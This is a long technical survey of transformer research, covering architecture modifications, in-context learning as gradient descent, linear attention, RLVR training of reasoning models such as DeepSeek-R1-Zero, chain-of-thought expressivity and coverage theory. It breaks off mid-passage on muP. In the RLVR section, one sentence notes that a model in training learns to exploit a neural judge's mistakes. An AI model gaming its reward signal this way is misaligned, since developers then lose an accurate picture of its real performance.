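Most proposed changes to the transformer never caught on. Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of them on a model with 223 million parameters, using the same code and settings, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions included gated feed-forward layers, RMS normalization and mixtures of experts. Many of the successful changes were small, added parameters, or slowed the model down. Others came from the codebase the study used, which made Narang and colleagues suspect that reported gains often depend on implementation details. To check for their own mistakes, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct.

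Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline. One, which moved some normalization back to the end of the layer, failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%.

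In the same study, replacing softmax with a function that scores each token independently raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 percentage points. A theory that predicts the loss would not have predicted most of this drop.

These tests may underrate some changes. Zhao and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens, too short to show any benefit for long documents, and left out linear attention. They also gave every modification the same training settings. Hyper-connections lost two points under those settings and failed to train at 3 billion parameters. However, DeepSeek uses a repaired version in a model hundreds of times larger.

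Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much training computation each improvement saves. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, and with a "retro" transformer that used the nonlinear function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of early transformers. As computation grew, the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one stayed at a nearly constant factor, while its advantage over the LSTM widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

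They then extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Change | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose benefit does not grow with scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the move from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far beyond that size greatly magnifies small errors in the trend. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The comparison between old and new transformers is more reliable because it shows without extrapolation that the two improve at nearly the same rate.

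Training computation is only one measure of progress. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, 437 times less than the first DeepSeek model. This reduction barely affects Gundlach and colleagues' measure, but it determines whether a company can afford to run a model on very long texts.

### One design or steady drift

These facts support two opposite views of the transformer. One is that it is a single stable design with replaceable parts, since its basic plan (attention, separate processing of each token and a residual stream) has lasted since 2017. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the model retains the transformer architecture. A theorist who wants to know why loss falls at a certain rate as models grow can treat the transformers of 2017 and 2023 as nearly the same object.

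On the other view, the design has changed gradually, and even gradual changes can invalidate an exact theorem. For example, the weights in the original softmax attention add up to one, so the output always lies within the range of the values. DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the denominator, so the weights can add up to much less than one. A proof that relies on the original property therefore does not strictly hold for the new design. The proof is easy to repair in this case because the extra term acts exactly like an additional token with the value zero, and the weights add up to one again when that token is included.

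Other proofs are harder to repair. Jacot and colleagues' proof about the neural tangent kernel assumed smooth functions, but the output of a mixture of experts can change abruptly when the router switches experts. The account of double descent in linear regression relied on gradient descent finding the weights with the smallest sum of squares, and Muon takes a different path. The work needed to adapt a proof to a new design therefore depends on what the proof relied on, and ranges from changing a line to finding a new argument.

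The transformer's general plan has lasted since 2017, but designs for its attention mechanism have been replaced quickly since about 2024, and its other parts have changed at rates in between. Neither view can therefore be right for every theory. All of these changes affect one body of theory, because it is about the attention layer itself.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

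In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues studied in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. They trained transformers from scratch on prompts made of input-output pairs, using a new random linear function to generate each prompt. The trained networks predicted the next output about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions. The networks therefore had to be carrying out some kind of fitting procedure as they read the prompt.

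von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the procedure is gradient descent. They made one change to the standard attention layer, which was to remove the softmax. With a single number $x_i$ as each input and $y_i$ as its output, the argument takes two lines. Fit the model $y = wx$ to the examples, starting from $w = 0$, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

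$$w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$$

and the prediction for a query $x_q$ is then

$$\hat{y} = w\,x_q = \sum_i (\eta y_i)\,(x_i\,x_q)$$

The right-hand side is also the formula for linear attention. The query is $x_q$, the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the values are $\eta y_i$, and each value's weight is proportional to $x_i x_q$, the product of its key and the query.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and ask for the output at 3. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives

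$$w = 0.1\,(2\times 1 + 4\times 2) = 1, \qquad \hat{y} = 1\times 3 = 3$$

Linear attention adds the same products in a different order: 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The true answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. If each further layer takes another step, the weight becomes 1.5 after two layers and 1.75 after three, giving predictions of 4.5 and 5.25.

A step size of 0.2 would give the right weight for this prompt in one step. But with the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the same step size gives a weight of 8 instead of 2. A single layer therefore needs a compromise step size that works for typical prompts.

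The example also shows how much the softmax matters. With the outputs 2 and 4 as values and the same keys and query, softmax attention gives the second example a weight of 0.95 and predicts 3.9. Its prediction is a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it can never reach 6.

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear-attention layers to see whether they would learn such weights. Each prompt had ten examples with ten inputs each. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs larger or smaller than those in training, and made almost identical predictions. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones left the error unchanged, which suggests that the two were essentially the same solution. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for directions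 in which the inputs vary more.

Theorists then asked whether training must lead to this solution. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues proved that for one linear-attention layer and random regression prompts, the best weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning lets the step size differ between directions, which helps when one input varies far more than another. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for gradient descent without preconditioning. These results about the best weights do not establish that training reaches them. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) credits another group with showing that a simplified transformer trained with gradient-based methods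 does learn linear functions in context.

The algebra linking a linear layer trained by gradient descent to a weighted sum over its training examples is older than the transformer. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) traces it to work from 1964, but points out that it does not cover the softmax used in practical transformers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that softmax transformers may get around this by classifying in context through gradient descent on a kernel model. The exponential of a match score is itself a measure of similarity, so it can serve as a kernel.

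### The objection from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that theorists had proved that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on some task, but had suggested the much stronger claim that any language model pretrained on ordinary text learns from its prompt in this way.

They argue in part that these studies trained networks only on regression prompts, which directly rewarded learning in context. Pretraining text contains few neat lists of inputs and outputs, so language models acquire the ability as a by-product.

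They also found that for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. Von Oswald and colleagues also average the loss over the examples, so their layer has to divide by the number of examples in the prompt, and a fixed set of weights has no obvious way to adjust to that number.

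Changing the order of the examples is a more direct test of whether learning from a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its predictions varied with the order, and by a different amount from those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. In further experiments with several data sets and numbers of examples, learning from a prompt and fine-tuning also changed the model's output in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

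The evidence from sparse weights is the weakest part of the objection. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction, so the individual matrices can look quite different and contain far fewer zeros. Their networks also didn't need inputs and outputs to be joined in advance, because early layers learned to combine them. In a second paper in 2023, von Oswald and others trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence and again found signs of gradient descent inside them. This partly answers the complaint about training, although the sequences came from simple artificial rules and were very unlike text.

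Nobody has given an equally good answer to the experiments on LLaMA-7B. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. The theory is well supported for small transformers trained on regression but remains a conjecture for language models. This gap already existed in 2022, so later changes in architecture did not cause it.

### Linear attention in production models

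Removing the softmax was originally a simplification to make the mathematics manageable. Since then, some developers have removed it from most of their attention layers to save computation. In the example above, linear attention needs to store only the weight $w$, the running sum of $\eta y_i x_i$, and can discard the examples. Its memory stays the same size however long the text becomes.

But a running sum has a weakness. If the two examples appear ten times in the prompt, plain linear attention adds 1 to the weight each time and ends at 10, although the right weight is 2. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Qwen uses, corrects this. For a single number as key $k_t$ and value $v_t$, it updates its memory by

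$$w_t = \alpha_t w_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t\,\big(v_t - \alpha_t w_{t-1}k_t\big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. The bracket is the error of the existing memory on the new example, so the layer stores only what it did not already know. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is 0.2 after the first example, 0.92 after the second, and 1.996 after ten repetitions of both.

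This update is exactly a step of gradient descent on the squared error for the latest example, with step size $\beta_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$ first shrinks the old memory, which lets the layer forget. Von Oswald's construction and Gated DeltaNet both draw on 2021 work by Imanol Schlag and colleagues, who interpreted linear attention as a network that rewrites its own weights as it processes its input. This shared source partly explains why the construction fits Gated DeltaNet so well.

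Theorists extended the earlier results to such gates while the layers were coming into use. In *Gating is Weighting*, Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) showed that stacked layers of gated linear attention can carry out a weighted form of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the gates determine how much each example counts. If a gate halves the memory of plain linear attention before each new example, the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) gives a weight of 0.9, and the reverse order gives 0.6. Such weighting is useful when a prompt contains several tasks, because the layer can discount examples from a different task. The paper also identifies conditions under which the gates provably help.

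The gates make gradient descent sensitive to the order of the examples, which doesn't affect batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues had acknowledged that the conclusion they drew from order sensitivity might change if the architecture of language models changed. But LLaMA-7B has no such gates, so the new result can't explain its behaviour.

In the Qwen team's own test of two 25-billion-parameter models, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, and a model with only softmax attention averaged 49.9%. A hybrid that replaced the Gated DeltaNet layers with attention to the last 128 tokens averaged 51.2%. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't show which component caused each improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently arrived at the three-to-one ratio. It also reports that removing the linear-attention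 layers from an earlier Qwen model harmed its predictions far more than removing the softmax layers, but the model has three times as many linear-attention layers.

Evidence from smaller networks is less favourable. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares DeltaNet and softmax layers at increasing widths. DeltaNet had lower (better) perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 2.79 at a width of 128 and by 1.12 at 512, but softmax had lower perplexity by 0.10 at 1,024. These results are compatible with those from larger models if larger models benefit mainly from combining the two kinds of layer. The Qwen team keeps some softmax layers because a memory of fixed size can't reproduce every earlier token exactly.

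A Gated DeltaNet layer takes gradient steps by design, whatever weights it learns, so Shen and colleagues' doubts about special weights don't apply to it. But it fits keys to values that the network itself learns to produce, and this fitting need not correspond to the task in the prompt. In 2025 von Oswald and others extended the idea with MesaNet, whose layers solve the fitting problem almost exactly at each token, and trained MesaNet language models of about a billion parameters. DeepSeek has kept softmax in all its attention layers, so for its models the theory of linear attention is still as much of a simplification as it was in 2022.

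## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 are still transformers, but developers train them with reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method. DeepSeek described its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The move to this kind of training took about a year, and assumptions shared by most of the theories described so far no longer hold under it. It is therefore a harder test of the objection than any new transformer layer.

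### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure. They took a pretrained model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. Training then repeated three steps:

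1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program checks each final answer, for example by running the model's code on test cases, and rewards correct ones. It also rewards attempts that keep the reasoning separate from the answer.
3. An update makes the better attempts at each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

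An attempt counts as good or bad only in comparison with the others at the same question. If the $G$ attempts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. When all eight attempts get the same reward, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

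Every token in an attempt, including the useless ones, gets the same advantage, so a single comparison carries little information. R1-Zero's training made up for this by using about 5.3 million attempts, 512 for each of its 10,400 updates. It also penalized the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 updates.

During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, although training did not reward length, and it began to check and revise its work. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in one response, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training stages to produce R1.

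### Assumptions that reinforcement learning removed

The error bounds for image networks, the neural tangent kernel and the account of single-pass training all treat the training data as given, but in RLVR the data depend on what the model can already do. If each attempt at a question has a 1% chance of success, 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups do, and the rest contain no example of how to find the answer.

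Unlike the pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts fresh text, the loss in R1-Zero's training doesn't measure the model's performance. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the main part of the loss is zero at the start of an update whether the model solves 10% of the questions or 90%. Developers watch the reward instead, but a high reward can also mislead when a neural network judges the answers, because a model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore didn't use neural networks to judge the reasoning tasks. They used them for tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates.

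Earlier theories also describe a network as a function that passes an input once through a fixed number of layers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it runs the whole network again for each one, with its earlier tokens as part of the input. Theorists had studied this difference before o1 existed.

### What intermediate steps add to a transformer

In 2022 researchers found that language models answer many questions better if they first write out the steps of their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Theorists soon asked whether these steps let a transformer solve problems it otherwise could not. They used circuit complexity, which studies how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a problem.

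The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. A gate in these circuits can take many inputs and test whether most of them are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The class P contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, and NC¹ lies inside P. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

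A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, each of which combines many tokens at once. It can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer of polynomial size can do it in a single pass for series of every length. A transformer that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to work out the effect of one swap at a time.

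Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved such results for school mathematics. One of their tasks is to evaluate an expression such as 7 × (6 + 5 − 9) modulo a prime, so that every number fits in one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can't give the result directly for expressions of every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate an expression of any length if it writes out the steps, which in this example are 7 × (11 − 9), then 7 × 2, then 14. They proved the same for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough to write out the solution step by step.

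A transformer that must answer at once is limited by its depth rather than by the total amount of computation. Each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so a five-layer network that writes 100 tokens can carry out up to 500 layers of computation in sequence. In experiments, transformers that had to answer at once mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could also handle longer inputs than those in their training data.

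In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how many steps are needed. The table gives their results for an input of length $n$.

| Intermediate steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need memory of order $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and at most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to $n$ |
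| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The upper limits hold for ordinary transformers with the limited precision described above. The positive results need a slightly unusual design in which attention averages equally over the best-matching tokens, a token cannot attend to itself, and the network can normalize selected parts of the numbers that represent a token.

Developers have since changed the normalization, among other parts, but the proof still holds. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalization to compare numbers that the network computed at different positions and therefore divided by different lengths. They store a pair $(x, y)$ as $(x, y, -x, -y)$ and normalize it, so that (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2) give the same result. These four numbers always have a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean does nothing, and the newer RMS normalization, which skips that step, works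 equally well.

The move to linear attention could matter more because linear attention has a fixed-size memory. Feng and colleagues proved that recurrent networks of constant size, which have the same limit, can't solve the tasks in their paper by writing out the same steps. Current hybrids may avoid this problem because they keep some softmax layers.

Later work extended the theory without overturning it. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Zhiyuan Li and others with showing in 2024 that intermediate steps help even when numerical precision is fixed. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any computer program.

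Both 2023 papers came out about a year before o1, so in this case the theory came before the new kind of model. However, it came after chain-of-thought prompting, and it proves only that suitable weights exist. It does not imply that rewarding correct answers would lead a model to find useful steps by itself.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model that answers more questions after RLVR may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the usual estimate from $n$ attempts of which $c$ are correct:

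$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt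 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same results. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one raised its success rate at every number of attempts.

With many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. On AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the pattern was the same on coding problems.

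In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia replied with *ProRL*, arguing that such runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically replaced the reference model as DeepSeek had done. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve in any number of attempts. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

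The results of 2026 support both sides. In one test reported in *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer run. The team had not tried the *ProRL* method, and 30 problems are too few for a general conclusion.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that counted as gains from a small model's training. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, though only 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. However, continuing a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the study describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

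*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the strongest evidence for new abilities. During training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This alone proves little, because a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and may well succeed when tested again without any training. A second experiment avoids this problem by training the model only on problems where it had failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the base model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. The study concludes that pass@k falls because training continues on problems the model can already solve, so it can fall even while the model gains new abilities.

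The two sides also mean different things by an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 100 steps about once in five billion attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 170. Training may only have made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice. Whether this counts as sharpening or as a new ability depends on whether one looks at single steps or solved problems.

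*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first description. It examines the network's internal representations and finds that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors. Most of these studies used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger training runs that companies do not publish.

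### Coverage by the base model

Both sides accept that the base model matters, because reinforcement learning can reward only attempts that the model actually makes. Theorists describe this with coverage, an established idea in the theory of reinforcement learning. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, adapted it to language models two months after R1 appeared. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best model under a penalty for moving away from the base model. The coverage coefficient is

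$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

If the best model nearly always gives a proof that the base model writes once in a million attempts, $C$ is about a million. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by drawing responses from such models needs at least about

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R/\beta}\right\}$$

of them, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is about 22,000, because a strong penalty keeps the best model close to the base model. With DeepSeek's value of 0.001, the second term is astronomically large and coverage sets the limit.

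The theorem shows that an algorithm that deliberately looks for informative responses needs relatively few checks of whether an answer is right, even if coverage is poor, but it still needs an enormous number of responses to choose from. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps both numbers close to their minimum.

They also found that, under further assumptions, the algorithm can avoid the limit by exploring from partly finished responses. If a correct response has 100 tokens and the base model gets each one right half the time, the whole response has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With exploration from partly finished responses, the work required depends on the factor of two for each token rather than the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole response.

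Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked why pretraining gives a model good coverage in the first place. They count how often the true distribution of text $\pi$ produces a response that the model $\hat\pi$ makes at least $N$ times too unlikely:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right]$$

A small value means that about $N$ attempts will usually include a good response, as long as good responses are reasonably common in the training text.

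The pretraining loss gives only weak information about this. If the model's loss on a whole response exceeds the lowest possible loss by $D$, then

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\ln(N/e)}$$

For $D = 2$ and $N = 1{,}000$ the bound is 0.34. If responses are ten times as long and the model is equally good at each token, $D$ is 20 and the bound is 3.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

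Coverage can be good even when the loss is terrible. Suppose a response should occur once in 1,000 times and the training data contain 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing in the data. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though it misses only 0.1% of responses. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it lowers the loss, without the harmful dependence on length.

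Their experiments on finding paths through graphs support the distinction. The loss gap shrank steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the version of the model with the lowest loss was not always the best starting point. Part of the analysis covers a single pass through the data, as in actual pretraining, but assumes the network's features stay fixed. Developers also can't measure coverage directly, because they don't know the true distribution.

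Reinforcement learning can reduce the coverage that pretraining provided. Each update changes the scores from which the softmax computes the probabilities. In the simplest model, the score of response $i$ rises in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one with probability 0.4 and the other with 0.1, and all other responses are wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so the common solution's score rises by 0.2 and the rare one's by only 0.05. Both are correct, but the common one pulls further ahead with every update.

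*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves how bad this can get. In its example, the best response starts with a reasonable probability but loses probability to a slightly worse one. The average reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer would see nothing wrong. Before training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, the probability of the best response must fall to order $e^{-1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$, which is about one in 70 billion for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The theorem concerns one basic algorithm and a specially built example, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that in practice, too, training can destroy solutions that the base model reached on some attempts. It also tests a way of anchoring the model to its earlier behaviour on such problems.

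### Curves that level off

Developers also want to know how much a longer training run will help. For pretraining they use scaling laws, in which the loss keeps falling as a power of the computation. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues looked for a counterpart in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. The success rate on new problems followed an S-shaped curve:

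$$R(C) = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used, $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to achieve half the possible gain, and $B$ controls the steepness. For example, with $R_0$ = 20%, $A$ = 60%, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 1,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 40% after 1,000 hours, 52% after 4,000 and 58% after 16,000, so the last quadrupling of computation adds only six points.

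When fitted to the early results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the curves predicted its later results. Many details of the method, such as how to normalize the advantages, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Other choices changed the ceiling itself, so the base model alone does not determine it, though a strict reading of Yue and colleagues might suggest that it does.

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any such curve must eventually level off. The formula describes the curve but has no derivation. Developers can use it to stop a poor run early, but it doesn't explain why one method has a higher ceiling than another, and the fitted numbers apply only to the model and problems tested.

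### Policy gradients and small updates

The update rule at the centre of RLVR is much older than the transformer. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 for the small networks of that time. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, the slope of the average reward is

$$\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$$

because the slope of $p$ equals $p$ times the slope of $\log p$. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a developer can estimate it by sampling some. The formula never uses the slope of the reward, which is why an ordinary program can do the checking. It requires only that the network's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) states the objective of RLVR in the same form.

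Subtracting a constant from all the rewards leaves this average unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy. R1-Zero's advantage subtracts the group mean for this reason. Dividing by the standard deviation is a later addition, and it changes what the training optimizes. It multiplies the influence of a question with success rate $p$ by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and 10 for one it solves 1% of the time.

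Williams's formula gives the direction of a training step. To work out how many steps training needs, theorists need further assumptions, which current practice doesn't always satisfy. For instance, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes a reference model that never changes, whereas DeepSeek replaced its reference model about 25 times during R1-Zero's training.

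The kernel view of fine-tuning may also apply to reinforcement learning, if it changes a model only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. Training only those parameters gave almost the same model.

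Rounding accounts for some of this. Developers usually store parameters with about two to three significant digits, so a parameter near 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At R1-Zero's learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 typical steps in the same direction. Hanqing Zhu and colleagues argued later in 2025 that limited precision hides many tiny updates. They also argued that the visible updates fall in similar parts of the network from run to run because the pretrained weights steer them there.

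The kernel picture requires the slopes of the outputs to stay nearly constant during training. The number of changed parameters doesn't determine whether it applies, and 5% of a model with seven billion parameters is still 350 million. Foster and colleagues assume a model that fits the kernel picture, in which only the last layer learns, and cite the 2023 evidence on fine-tuning in support.

A nearly linear change in the network could produce a rise as large as R1-Zero's, from 15.6% to 77.9%, because small changes in token probabilities compound over long responses. If the log-probability of each token in a 10,000-token solution rises by 0.01, the whole solution becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely. However, near-constant slopes remain an assumption for a run as long as R1-Zero's.

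## Results that survived a change of architecture

Williams's 1992 policy gradient formula still works for language models because it assumes almost nothing about the network. Some newer results have also held up after researchers moved on from the networks they first tested. These results concern the best learning rate for a wider network, the decrease in loss with scale, the curvature of the loss surface during training, and the similarity between internal representations of different networks.

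### Learning rates for wider networks

Before training, a developer must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the random initial weights. Testing many values on a full-size model costs too much, so developers want to find good values on a small model and reuse them. This often fails when networks are set up in the usual way. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, reports a test with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best value for the narrowest network made the widest one train very badly or not at all.

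Maximal update parametrization (muP), which came out of the search for infinitely wide networks that learn features, corrects this. Its main rule follows from an argument about a single unit that computes the sum of $w_j x_j$ over $n$ inputs $x_j$, whose size does not depend on $n$. The weights are random at first, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Initial weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore keep the output about the same size as $n$ grows.

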